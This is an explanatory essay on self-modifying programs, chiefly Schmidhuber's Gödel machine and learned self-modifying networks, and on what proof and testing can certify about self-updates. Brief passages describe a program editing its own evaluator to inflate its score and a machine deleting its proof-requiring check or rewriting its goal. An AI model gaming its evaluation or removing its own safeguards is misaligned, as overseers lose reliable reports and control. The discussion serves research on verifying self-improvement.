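# Gödel machines and learned self-modification: proof, testing and unverified self-updates

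## Two ways a program can change itself

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions, or the numbers that govern its behaviour, while it runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after finding a mathematical proof that the rewrite is useful. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, instead built a neural network that computes changes to itself using a procedure it learned in training. Every change takes effect at once, without first being checked for usefulness.

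A repair shop can illustrate both ways. It has one mechanic and a program that orders the day's jobs. One day there are three jobs, which need 5 hours, 1 hour and 3 hours in order of arrival. If the mechanic does them in that order, the customers wait 5, 6 and 9 hours, a total of 20. If the mechanic does the shortest job first, they wait 1, 4 and 9 hours, a total of 14.

Suppose the program contains a line that puts the jobs in order of arrival, and a candidate rewrite would put the shortest first. One can easily prove that the rewrite is good. If a longer job of *a* hours is directly ahead of a shorter one of *b* hours, swapping them makes one customer wait *b* hours more and the other *a* hours less, and affects nobody else. Total waiting therefore falls by *a* − *b* hours. Repeating such swaps turns any queue into one that runs from shortest to longest, so no other order has a lower total.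 This argument covers every list of jobs that the shop will ever receive, including lists nobody has seen. It assumes that there is one mechanic, that all jobs are present in the morning, that the estimates of the hours are correct, and that only total waiting matters. If the estimates are wrong, the proof is still valid, but the new order may not minimise waiting.

The learned version changes itself without such an argument. The program scores each job as the days it has waited minus *w* times the hours it needs, and the job with the highest score goes first. When *w* is 0, the shop takes jobs in order of arrival, and when *w* is large, it takes short jobs first. Every evening the program uses a procedure it learned in training to compute a new *w* from the day's records, and it orders the next day's queue with that value. Whether the new queue is better depends on how good the training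 was.

### Code, weights and training

The line about arrival is code, an instruction a programmer can read, and the number *w* is a weight. A neural network consists mostly of weights, which determine what it computes from a given input. There are usually so many of them (about 968,000 in the network that Irie and colleagues trained on video games) that a person can rarely say what a single one means. Irie and colleagues call the weights the network's program, which seems fair, since changing them changes what the network computes.

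Weights come from training, and the usual method is gradient descent. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. At each step the training procedure works out how the loss slopes at the current weights and moves them a little way downhill:

new weights = old weights − step size × slope of the loss

Suppose the best *w* for the shop is 4 and the loss is ½(*w* − 4)², whose slope is *w* − 4. Starting from 0 with a step size (learning rate) of 0.5, *w* goes to 2, then 3, then 3.5, halving the remaining distance each time. The procedure needs only the slope at each step, so the best value doesn't have to be known in advance.

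An update rule is a procedure that turns experience into changes to weights. Gradient descent is one that people designed by hand. *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016) replaced it with a learned rule, a neural network with its own weights that received information about another network's performance and output changes to that network's weights. Training a system to become better at learning is called meta-learning.

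For the repair shop, meta-learning might begin with a programmer simulating a few thousand shops. In each one, the program runs for a month and adjusts *w* every evening using a rule that contains adjustable numbers. At the end of the month, the simulation adds up the waiting time, and gradient descent changes the numbers in the rule so that the total would have been slightly lower. After enough simulated months, the programmer stops and installs the program in a real shop, where the rule keeps changing *w* without further training from outside.

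Koch (2026) argues in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* that whether training counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If an engineer retrains the shop program every night on a separate computer, the engineer has modified it. If the retraining routine is part of the program, the program has modified itself, because its own operation produced the change. Self-modification doesn't require self-awareness. Koch calls a modification blind when no internal representation of what changes helps to cause the change, and counts ordinary gradient descent as blind. A Gödel machine's self-modification is not blind, because its proofs work from a description of its own code.

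Those proofs also require a utility function, a formal rule that assigns a number to outcomes. The system should make this number as high as possible. For the shop, it could be minus the total hours of waiting, so that −14 is better than −20. In Schmidhuber's design, the axioms inside the program define the utility function, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The loss in gradient descent does a similar job, but it is part of the training procedure and need not exist anywhere in the trained program.

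Many recent systems combine weights and code. They are built on a foundation model, a large pretrained network (usually a language model) that serves as the base for other systems. The model acts through agent code, an ordinary program of prompts, tools and workflow. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write such an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and control logic around the model. Either can change. Changing the weights takes a lot of computation and affects behaviour broadly, while a prompt edit is quick and easy to undo. In the shop, a sentence in the prompt about short repairs could serve the same purpose as *w*. Ren and colleagues count only changes that outlast the current task as self-improvement, so a plan that the model drafts for one job and then discards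 does not qualify.

### Three questions

Three questions apply to any self-modifying program: what proposes a change, what test the change must pass, and what stays fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, sorts 1,250 papers by similar questions: what the system improves and who validates the improvement.

Almost any mechanism can propose a change. A Gödel machine has a proof searcher, a part of the program that works systematically through candidate rewrites and possible proofs. In a self-modifying network, the current weights compute the change. A language model can read the records of its own failures and suggest an edit to the agent code, which avoids a blind search through low-level instructions. The proposer matters more when the test for accepting changes is less reliable. If the test never accepted a bad change, random edits would be good enough as proposals, given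 enough time. With no test, the program adopts every proposed change, so whether it improves depends entirely on the proposer.

An acceptance test is the check that a proposed change must pass before the system keeps it. The test can be a proof or a measurement. To measure, the shop could take jobs in order of arrival one week and short jobs first the next, then compare the totals. A run of small jobs in the second week would make the new order look better than it is, and results from two weeks are a poor guide to the Christmas rush. But a trial does not depend on the estimates being right, since the totals include the effects of any errors. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used coding benchmarks instead of proofs in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argued that, for most changes to an AI system, proving a benefit is impossible in practice.

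Neither option gives a perfect test. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) models self-improvement as a mechanism that proposes programs and a gate that must always accept or reject each one. If programs may run without limit and proposals may refer to themselves, no gate can accept exactly the changes that improve the system, even if the gate is hidden from the proposer. A time limit and a finite list of candidates make such a gate possible, but only relative to the limited score that it measures. In the general case, a designer must choose between accepting some changes that don't improve the system and rejecting some that do. Requiring proof leads to the second error, because it excludes good changes that cannot be proved good.

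*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) calls for a record of both the component that changes and the evaluation that stays fixed. If the shop program could edit its own scoring, it could drop every job above four hours from the total, which would improve the score without improving the queue. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns of the same problem in agents that modify their evaluators. It suggests freezing a set of candidate versions, scoring them with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference, and then checking which verdicts change and whether the changed ones agree with independent outcomes. The evaluation has to stay fixed for at least one comparison. Koch's framework allows it to be revised after that, so a system whose test is described as fixed may keep it fixed only for a single comparison.

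### Changing behaviour and changing the changer

A new value of *w* changes how the shop sorts its jobs, while a new rule for adjusting *w* leaves the current order unchanged but affects every later adjustment. Schmidhuber calls the modifiable parts of a learner its policy, and whatever modifies the policy the learning algorithm. If the learning algorithm has modifiable parts that also belong to the policy, the learner has a self-modifying policy and can modify the way it modifies itself.

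The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, used by psychologists, separates the ability to follow a rule from the ability to change it. A person sorts cards by colour, shape or number and hears only "right" or "wrong", and the tester later switches the rule without saying so. Koch distinguishes placing a card, the rule in force ("sort by color") and the strategy of changing the rule after repeatedly hearing "wrong". Some patients with frontal lobe damage can place cards perfectly well but have difficulty moving to a new rule, so they go on sorting by the old one.

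The repair shop shows why a fault in the changer is more serious than a fault in what it changes. With a step size of 0.5, each adjustment halves the distance between *w* and its best value of 4. If an accident sets *w* to 10, the error is 6, then 3, then 1.5, and is negligible within a week or so. If an accident instead sets the step size to 2.5, each adjustment multiplies the error by 1 − 2.5 = −1.5. Starting from 0, *w* jumps to 10, then to −5, then to 17.5, and gets further from 4 every evening. The update rule can correct *w*, but the program has no way to correct the rule itself. Not every fault in the step size makes the error grow. A step size of 0.4 would only make the program a little slower to correct *w*.

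If the program has an acceptance test that keeps a new *w* only when the loss falls, it rejects the jump from 0 to 10 and leaves *w* unchanged. The broken update rule then stops the shop's progress but does no other harm. A broken test, however, passes bad changes, and there may be no further check to catch them. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a version of this problem in which people or programs revise an evaluator using outputs it selected earlier, so each round can deepen its blind spots. A Gödel machine addresses the problem by requiring a proof that a rewrite is good for all the later self-changes it affects.

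Good changes to the changer also carry over, which is much of the appeal. They are hard to detect from an ordinary score, since the score may rise because the program behaves better, even if the changer has not improved. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a test that gives the earlier and later improvers the same starting systems and the same budget, then compares the systems they produce. In programming, the two kinds of improvement are harder to separate, because a program that gets better at editing code in general has probably got better at editing its own. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents* that this does not hold for other work, since a program that improves at writing poetry, for example, need not improve at rewriting itself.

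### What "unconstrained" means

Self-modification is unconstrained when changes take effect without passing an acceptance test, even if their size and form are limited. In the network of Irie and colleagues, the layout stays the same and every update has the same mathematical form. A fixed function also keeps the step size between 0 and 1, which would have ruled out the step size of 2.5 in the repair shop example. It would still allow a modest step towards a bad value, because the same weights compute that value.

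Even when a network's self-updates are unverified, its training involves testing. The network's initial weights encode what *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* (2023) calls "the seed self-modification algorithm". Gradient descent shaped these weights according to how well the resulting changes worked over many training tasks. The individual changes go untested, though, and the network may make them in response to inputs unlike anything in training. The changes need not be permanent. In their video-game experiments, Irie and colleagues reset the weights at the end of each episode.

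How much of itself a program can change is separate from how strictly its changes are tested. A Gödel machine has the strictest test, yet it may replace all of its software, including the part that searches for proofs. The self-modifying network has no test, but it can change only the numbers in a matrix whose size and update formula its designers chose.

A program can also test a change after it has taken effect. Before the Gödel machine, Schmidhuber and his co-workers used the success-story algorithm, which lets self-changes take effect and from time to time undoes those that have not led to a faster flow of reward. This is still an acceptance test, since a change must pass it to survive. In the repair shop, though, customers could have a bad week before the old order was restored.

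## The Gödel machine: change only after proof

A Gödel machine runs two programs on one computer. One deals with the outside world, while the other searches for a proof that rewriting the software would be worthwhile. Schmidhuber's design reached its fifth version in 2006. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves. The machine also depends on self-reference, since its proofs are about the software that produces them.

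### The machine and its goal

The computer works in steps, from *t* = 1 to the end of its life at *t* = *T*, which may be unknown. At each step, the contents of its memory form a string of bits, the state *s*(*t*), and the state of everything outside the machine is *Env*(*t*). Named parts of the memory hold the current step number (*time*), the inputs (*x*), the outputs (*y*) and the software (*p*). The software at step 1, *p*(1), contains an initial problem solver, *e*(1), the proof searcher and its axioms. The solver can use any method, even a poor one. In the repair shop, it could be the program that takes jobs in order of arrival.

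Rewards reach the machine as numbers among its inputs. Its goal is usually to collect as much reward as it can expect over the rest of its life:

u(s, Env) = E_μ[ r(time) + r(time + 1) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here *r*(*time*) is the reward at the current step, and the sum runs to the last step, *T*. E is the expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Those probabilities come from μ, the distribution that governs how the environment reacts. The machine doesn't need μ itself, only a set *M* of distributions that includes μ. The bar means "given", so the average covers only futures that can follow from the current state of the machine and its environment.

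The sum starts at the current time, so it excludes rewards already received. Computing time affects utility because the machine can't use a step to collect rewards if it spends that step searching for proofs. An action that prolongs the machine's life can also raise utility by adding terms to the sum. A designer could choose another formal goal, such as reward in the worst case or reward per unit of time.

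### Axioms

Every proof starts from axioms, which the designer writes into *p*(1). Schmidhuber lists six kinds and gives examples of what they express:

| Kind of axiom | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How the memory changes from one step to the next | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless a jump is due |
| Reward | What inputs are worth, and what computing and acting cost | The input "11" adds 3 to the total reward |
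| Environment | How inputs may depend on earlier outputs | The current input always identifies the state of the environment |
| Uncertainty and strings | The rules of arithmetic, probability and string handling | Used to derive that a certain input will follow within 15,597 steps with probability above 0.998 |
| Initial state | The contents of the memory at step 1 | Bits 7 to 9 are 010 |
| Utility | The goal | The formula for *u* above |

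The environment axioms can be weak or strong. A weak one might state only that some computable probability distribution produces the inputs, while a strong one might describe a completely predictable environment. Stronger axioms make more theorems provable, but they are also more likely to be false.

The initial-state axioms must describe *p*(1), which includes the axioms themselves. Schmidhuber solves this by noting that a program can contain a routine that prints the whole program. The routine uses one piece of text twice, first as instructions and then as a quotation of those instructions. It therefore doesn't need a second complete copy, and avoids the endless series of descriptions within descriptions that a full self-description would seem to require. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, built a self-modifying program on this principle,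 known in logic as Kleene's second recursion theorem. They proved that, with a Gödel machine's proof test and proof searcher installed, their program would make exactly the same sequence of rewrites as a Gödel machine.

### How the machine builds a proof

A proof is a sequence of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule of inference. The searcher looks for proofs by running small programs called proof techniques, whose output is a proof. It doesn't list all possible proofs in order of length, because the time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs. A short program can write a long proof, for example by repeating the same argument for a thousand memory cells.

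A proof technique can read any part of the memory, including the code of the searcher that is running it. Six special instructions allow it to work on the proof and prepare a rewrite:

- *get-axiom(n)* adds the *n*th axiom to the proof.
- *apply-rule(k, m, n)* applies the *k*th rule of inference to statements *m* and *n* and adds the result. If the rule does not fit, the technique stops.
- *delete-theorem(m)* removes a statement to free memory.
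- *state2theorem(m, n)* reads bits *m* to *n* of the memory and adds what it finds as a theorem.
- *set-switchprog(m, n)* copies bits from the technique's scratch area into *switchprog*, the candidate program that would carry out the rewrite.
- *check()* tests whether the proof has reached its goal and, if so, starts the switch.

No other instruction can change the proof, so a technique cannot insert a statement that doesn't follow from the axioms and observations. The machine can therefore accept a finished proof without rechecking each line. Schmidhuber's shorter account in *Completely Self-referential Optimal Reinforcement Learners* (2005) has only five instructions because it omits *delete-theorem*.

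The instruction *state2theorem* lets proofs use the machine's experience. If a technique calls it at step 7,770,000 to read bits 6 to 9, it might add the theorem that these bits were 1001 at step 7,775,555. The instruction needs the 5,555 steps in between to make its checks and read the clock. One check is whether the bits could change while it is reading them. If they could, it adds nothing. In the repair shop, a technique could turn yesterday's recorded repair times into premises with this instruction. It could also run a piece of code and record the output, which is sometimes quicker than deducing it.

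### The target theorem and the switch

Before the machine may run *switchprog*, it must prove a statement of one particular form, the target theorem:

u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '1'), Env(t₁)] > u[s(t₁) ⊕ (switchbit(t₁) = '0'), Env(t₁)]

Here *t*₁ is a step in the near future, and *switchbit* is a single bit in memory, initially 0. If it is set to 1, control passes to *switchprog*; otherwise the present software keeps running and continues its search for other rewrites. The sign ⊕ means "with this one change", so the left side is the utility of the state at step *t*₁ with *switchbit* set to 1, and the right side is the utility of the same state with *switchbit* set to 0.

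The target theorem must specify a time, *t*₁, because the comparison depends on the time left and because checking and switching take time. When a technique calls *check()*, it reads the last statement in the proof. If that statement is a target theorem, *check()* tests whether it can still set *switchbit* before step *t*₁. If *t*₁ is too close, nothing happens, and the machine needs a new proof with a later *t*₁. Otherwise *check()* sets the bit to 1, waits until *t*₁ has passed and hands control to *switchprog*. Nothing else can set the bit or start *switchprog*.

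Schmidhuber also allows a relaxed target theorem, with ≥ in place of >. A machine that uses it rewrites itself once it can prove that the change will not make things worse. This makes more rewrites possible, though some may bring no benefit.

### An invented example

An example with made-up numbers illustrates the two sides of the target theorem. A machine has 1,000,000 steps left and earns 1 unit of reward per 100 steps, because it spends half its time on the proof search. A candidate rewrite would delete the proof searcher and give all the time to the solver. The rewrite takes 1,000 steps, during which the machine earns nothing. Afterwards, it earns 1 unit per 50 steps. Under the axioms, no program earns reward faster than this, every rewrite takes 1,000 steps, and the next chance to switch is at least 2,000 steps away.

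If the machine switches now, it earns at the new rate for 999,000 steps, which yields 999,000 ÷ 50 = 19,980 units. If it waits for the next chance, it earns at most 20 units in the first 2,000 steps, nothing in the following 1,000, and 997,000 ÷ 50 = 19,940 in the rest, for a total of at most 19,960. Waiting longer lowers the total, because every further 100 steps earn 1 unit at the old rate instead of 2 at the new one. Never switching yields 10,000. Switching now therefore earns at least 20 units more than any alternative, so the target theorem is true.

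Most of the difficulty lies in bounding the value of waiting. To calculate the value of switching, the machine only has to analyse one program already in its memory. The value of waiting depends on every program the search might later produce, so the proof needs an upper bound that covers all of them, which the axioms provide here. Without the axiom about speed, the next discovery might earn 1 unit per 10 steps, and waiting 2,000 steps for it would yield 20 + 99,700 = 99,720 units. Even a program that earned 1 unit per 49.9 steps would make waiting better than switching. Without the axiom about how many steps a rewrite takes, a later rewrite might take none, and waiting would yield 20 + 19,960 = 19,980 units. This equals the value of switching, so the machine could pass the relaxed test but not the strict one.

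Real environments seldom come with a known limit on how well any program could do, but a rewrite that keeps the proof searcher may not need one. Suppose the candidate earned 1 unit per 50 steps and left the searcher able to find the same programs at the same times as before. The machine would then find any later program whether or not it switched now. If it switched, it would need a second rewrite to adopt the later program, but by step 2,000 it would have earned 20 units, as much as if it had waited, and it would pull further ahead until the later program was found. Switching would thus never be worse than waiting, however fast the later program might be.

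Schmidhuber gives a similar example of a rewrite that doubles the speed of one subroutine of the proof searcher. If the rewrite takes a negligible part of the machine's life, a proof can show that it is worthwhile without calculating the utility of making it or of not making it. He also expects small rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. In his example, a machine controls an agent with an empty fridge at 8 p.m., and the shops close at 8.30. There is no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be easy to prove that setting off now is better than staying at home, and the machine can work out the route later.

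### What "globally optimal" means

Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem applies to any rewrite that the machine makes after proving a target theorem. If the utility function is formal and the axioms are consistent, starting the rewrite has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce another one.

The proof compares the machine's two options at step *t*₁, which are to run the present *switchprog* or to leave *switchbit* at 0. If it leaves the bit at 0, the old software keeps running and its searcher keeps looking for rewrites. The utility of that option therefore already accounts for every rewrite the searcher would later find, the resulting rewards and the time lost in waiting. According to the target theorem, switching now has higher utility. If waiting for a later rewrite were better, the theorem would be false, and the machine could not have proved it from reliable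 axioms.

The target theorem thus already contains the comparison that the optimality theorem describes. Zhang and colleagues describe the test as comparing two lifelong paths, not the current program with a single candidate. In the invented example, suppose that another rewrite also deleted the searcher but gave only 1 unit per 90 steps. It would yield 11,100 units, more than the 10,000 from never switching, so a test that compared it only with the current program would accept it. But if the axioms guaranteed that the program earning 1 unit per 50 steps would turn up after 2,000 steps, waiting would yield 19,960 units, and the target theorem for the slower program would be false.

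A switch can be globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense even when a better program exists. Suppose a program exists that earns 1 unit per 10 steps, but the searcher would need 990,000 steps to find it. Waiting for it would yield 9,900 units during the search and 900 afterwards, a total of 10,800. Switching at once to the program that earns 1 unit per 50 steps would yield more and would be globally optimal. A machine with a better searcher might have found the faster program in time, so the result also depends on the searcher the machine starts with.

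The result depends on the axioms too. If they contradicted one another, the machine could prove anything, including that a disastrous rewrite was useful, so the theorem assumes they are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false, for example if they include wrong estimates of the shop's repair times. Schmidhuber uses axioms of probability to deal with an uncertain environment. All physical hardware makes errors, and to handle these he suggests a version of the machine whose theorems hold only with a stated probability. Probabilities help when the designer knows what is uncertain, but they are themselves assumptions that could be wrong.

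### What the search costs

The initial searcher divides its time among proof techniques according to a probability *P*(*w*) that the designer assigns to each technique *w*. If the programming language has *K* instructions, a simple choice is *P*(*w*) = *K*^(−*l*), where *l* is the number of instructions in *w*, so that shorter techniques get more time. The search runs in phases *i* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In phase *i*, the searcher runs each technique whose probability is at least 2^(−*i*) for up to 2^*i* × *P*(*w*) steps, then erases that technique's scratch work. A technique with probability 1/8 gets 1 step in phase 3, 2 steps in phase 4 and 4 steps in phase 5.

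The searcher restarts every technique from the beginning in each phase. This limits the repeated work to about the length of the current phase, because the time limits double from one phase to the next. Restarting also gives a technique another chance, since the memory it reads may have changed.

If a technique *w* running alone would find a proof in *f* steps, the schedule finds the proof in a number of steps proportional to *f* ÷ *P*(*w*). The factor 1/*P*(*w*) does not depend on how hard the proof is, so it counts as a constant. The search therefore takes O(*f*) steps, where O() notation describes how running time grows as problems get harder and leaves out constant factors. Schmidhuber proved that the initial searcher has the best possible order of complexity in this sense, ignoring constant factors.

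The constant can be enormous. In a language with 16 instructions, a technique that is 10 instructions long has a *P*(*w*) of 1/16¹⁰, or about one in a trillion. If the technique needs 1,024 steps, the schedule first gives it that many in phase 50, and by the end of that phase the search may have used about 2.3 × 10¹⁵ steps. A computer performing a billion steps per second would need up to 26 days. One more instruction in the technique multiplies this by 16, to about 14 months, and a technique of 20 instructions could take up to 78 billion years. The numbers are invented, but the same growth applies to any language with this choice of *P*.

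The designer can speed up the proof search by giving more probability to techniques that look promising, or by adding useful theorems as axioms so that the searcher need not prove them. After a success, the searcher can spend half its time on techniques that begin with the one that just worked, which helps if the next proof resembles the previous one. The machine can also rewrite the searcher. Schmidhuber ends his paper with the practical question of which theorems to include at the start.

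The Gödel machine differs from earlier work by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter mainly in that it can rewrite its proof searcher. Hutter's Hsearch takes a well-defined problem and looks for programs that provably solve it within provable time limits, while running the one with the best limit so far. It is almost as fast as the fastest program that provably solves the problem, apart from an additive constant. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, noted that this constant may be too large to ignore in practical applications. Hutter's AIXI(t,l), which chooses actions for reward, first examines every proof up to a fixed length, and the time this takes grows exponentially with that length. Both systems have a fixed proof searcher, so they can never reduce these delays. Schmidhuber put the typical slowdown at far more than a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

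A Gödel machine could use AIXI(t,l) as its initial solver and then improve on it. Schmidhuber imagines an environment in which the best policy is to keep pressing a lever. With simple enough axioms, a short proof could show that it is better to interrupt AIXI(t,l)'s long setup phase and start pressing. However, the initial searcher has to find the first useful proof at its original speed. If that takes longer than the machine's lifetime, the machine will never improve its searcher.

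This helps to explain why the design has remained mostly theoretical. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), Schmidhuber wrote that practical implementations did not yet exist and would probably require a careful choice of axioms and searcher. In a Machine Intelligence Research Institute interview, *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described building an actual Gödel machine as ongoing work. According to Zhang and colleagues, practical self-improving systems have since replaced proof with statistical estimates.

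### Rewriting the utility function and deleting the searcher

Once *switchprog* is running, it can overwrite all of the memory except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. It can therefore change the solver, the axioms, the utility function and the proof searcher.

The machine may therefore replace its utility function if it can prove that the change scores better under the old one. Suppose that whenever the shop program evaluates a plan, it recalculates the waiting time of every customer since the shop opened. Keeping a running total would lead to the same choices and save thousands of steps, so this change would score better. A replacement can also give the program a different goal. If a rich customer paid in advance for a program that would always put his cars first, the change might score better under the old function, provided that the payment was larger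 than the later losses.

*Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (Schmidhuber, 2009) considers whether the machine could install a bogus utility function that promises huge rewards for nothing. The promise alone would not justify the change, because the machine evaluates the rewrite with its present utility function, under which empty promises earn no reward. The paper applies the same rule to the axioms, which the machine may change only if it can prove from the old ones that the change is useful. For example, it might add a theorem it has already proved so that it doesn't have to prove it again. The rule keeps the machine from abandoning its original goal unless that goal itself justifies the change, but it doesn't help if the designer chose the wrong goal.

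The machine may also delete its proof searcher. Schmidhuber gives the example of an environment where the machine earns the most reward by repeating one action, which activates a "pleasure center", forever and as fast as possible. Searching for proofs would only slow the machine down, so it may delete the searcher and most of its other software. He writes that in such environments "reward is maximized by becoming dumb". He calls these environments uninteresting. In many cases, he expects the machine to keep searching for proofs and only speed up parts of the searcher or change the order in which it tries proofs.

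Still, the machine in the invented example deleted its searcher for an ordinary reason. The searcher was using half the machine's time, and the axioms implied that no discovery could make up for that time. The same would be true of many tasks with a known best method. After such a rewrite, the machine never again has to prove that a change is useful, because it has deleted the part that required proof. If its new software includes a routine that alters the code without any test, that routine will run. The initial software requires proof before any change, but that requirement lasts only as long as the machine's rewrites preserve it.

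### Can a later change undo the benefit?

Schmidhuber argues that the proof justifying the first switch already takes later changes into account. The utility function adds up reward until the end of the machine's life, so the value of switching includes the effects of every later change it leads to. This answers the concern that a good first rewrite could open the way to a destructive second one, since the target theorem covers a single switch and that switch may remove the test that made it safe. Schmidhuber makes the argument directly after the proof of the optimality theorem in the 2009 paper and repeats it in a lecture, Serious Science's *Gödel Machine*.

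In the invented example, suppose the first rewrite would lead to a second one that halved the machine's earnings from step 500,000 onwards. Switching now would then yield 9,980 units before that step and 5,000 from then on. The total of 14,980 is less than the 19,960 available from waiting, so the target theorem would be false and the machine would have no valid proof to act on. The same reasoning covers a third change caused by the second, and so on. Schmidhuber describes this as collapsing all the levels of learning to learn into one, because the machine needs no separate test for changes to the part of itself that makes changes.

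The reply is correct, but with the usual utility function it applies only to expected reward. Suppose a rewrite had a 99% chance of yielding 1 unit per 25 steps and a 1% chance of leading immediately to a change that ended all reward. Its expected yield would be about 39,560 units. If the expected yield of waiting were still only 19,960, the machine could prove the target theorem and make the rewrite despite the 1% risk of losing all further reward. A designer who found that risk unacceptable would need a different utility function, such as one based on the worst case.

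Unlike the success-story algorithm, the design also has no built-in way to reverse a rewrite that turns out badly, so it relies entirely on the proof that comes before the change. If the new software keeps a proof searcher, this proof has to cover later rewrites that the new searcher will accept based on proofs that do not exist yet. The old software then needs grounds for treating whatever the new software proves as true.

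## What a machine can and cannot prove about its own changes

A machine that changes itself only after proving the change is an improvement faces four obstacles. Some improvements cannot be proved. No procedure can judge every possible program. By a theorem of logic, a formal system cannot in general certify its own proofs. Any proof about the world depends on a description of the world that may be wrong.

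### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must therefore ignore improvements whose benefit it cannot prove, even with unlimited computing time. A real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long for its time and memory.

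Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, for example, shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. Suppose a machine runs forever and has a routine that looks for contradictions among the consequences of the machine's axioms. Keeping the routine reduces the machine's reward by 1 unit, once, and finding a contradiction at any time would add 1,000 units. If the axioms are consistent, the routine will never find anything, and deleting it would avoid the 1-unit loss. But a proof that deletion is better would also prove that the axioms are consistent. The machine can't have such a proof, so it keeps the useless routine.

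If the machine had a fixed lifetime, it would only need to prove that no contradiction turns up within the number of steps it can run. If this is true, a proof exists, because one can in principle write out every step of the search. But finding the proof may take longer than the machine has left to run.

Schmidhuber thinks these limits should not worry anyone, because humans can't do much either if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This seems to overlook what an engineer can do without a proof. An engineer can try the rewrite and measure the result, or can delete the routine after deciding, from long experience with the axioms, that the axioms are consistent. Either decision could be wrong, but people make most software improvements this way.

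### No test is right about every program

Some properties of a program depend only on what it computes. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it sorts the repair shop's jobs from shortest to longest. If one existed, we could use it to find out whether any program *M* eventually stops. We would give the checker a rewrite that first runs *M*, discards the result and then sorts the jobs. The rewrite sorts the jobs correctly if *M* stops and never reaches them if *M* runs forever, so checking the rewrite would show whether *M* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

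Schmidhuber replies that the theorem is about infinite domains, while a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. This makes every question about the machine's behaviour decidable in principle, since one could go through all the possible histories. But an environment that sends one bit per step for 100 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The machine still needs an argument that covers many cases together, as the swapping argument did for queues.

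The machine doesn't have to decide the question for every program. Rice's theorem rules out a test that is right about every program, but it allows one that accepts a rewrite when it has a proof and rejects everything else. Such a test could accept the rewrite above if *M* adds up ten numbers, and reject it if *M* is a search that nobody can show will end. Rice's theorem also implies that some true statements about programs have no proof. If true axioms settled the question for every program, a machine could decide it by listing all proofs until the answer appeared, which the theorem says is impossible.

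### Does safety survive the next change?

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that no algorithm can determine whether a system certified safe today will still be safe after its next self-change. In his model, a fixed update rule Φ turns each program *x* into a new program Φ(*x*). What the new program computes may depend only on what the old one computed. He assumes that a program that never produces any output is unsafe and stays unsafe after the update, and that the update makes at least one safe program unsafe.

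Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide, for every *x*, whether *x* and Φ(*x*) have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). This follows from Rice's theorem, because having the same status before and after the update is a property of what *x* computes that some but not all programs have.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support Gumbau Mezquita's inference that the question remains undecidable even for someone who knows that *x* is safe now. His own example contradicts this inference. A program in the example is safe if it gives an output for every input, and the update makes the program run forever on every input except 0. No updated program is safe, so "it will not survive" is always the right answer. The only undecidable part is whether an arbitrary program is safe to begin with.

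Other update rules do make his inference true. For example, an update might add 2 to every even output and make the program run forever where it would have given an odd one. A safe program then stays safe only if all its outputs are even. No algorithm can check this for every safe program, since a program might take a number of steps as input and output 0 if *M* is still running after that many steps and 1 if it has stopped. But the question can be easy for a particular program. If the original program outputs 0 for every input, successive updates make it output 2, then 4, then 6, and one line of arithmetic proves that it will always give an output.

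This example also refutes the paper's larger claim that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The program computes a new function after every update, the update rule meets all of Gumbau Mezquita's assumptions, and the proof of safety covers every future version. His theorem shows that no single algorithm works for all starting programs, but a designer can choose the starting program.

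Gumbau Mezquita also proves that a verifier that checks only a program's behaviour on finitely many inputs can miss bad behaviour on other inputs, at every stage of the program's development. This limits testing, but not a verifier that reasons from the code, because a proof that a program sorts correctly also covers lists that nobody has tried. He allows that a system restricted to a small set of permitted changes may escape his theorem, though the restriction would make it less able to improve. He also discusses requiring the system to attach a safety proof to each action, which makes checking fast but rules out safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

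### Why a machine cannot simply trust its successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which may approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gave the problem a form close to the Gödel machine. Its agent has a default action and an untrusted component, the suggester, that may propose another action with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. If a verifier finds the proof valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it takes the default.

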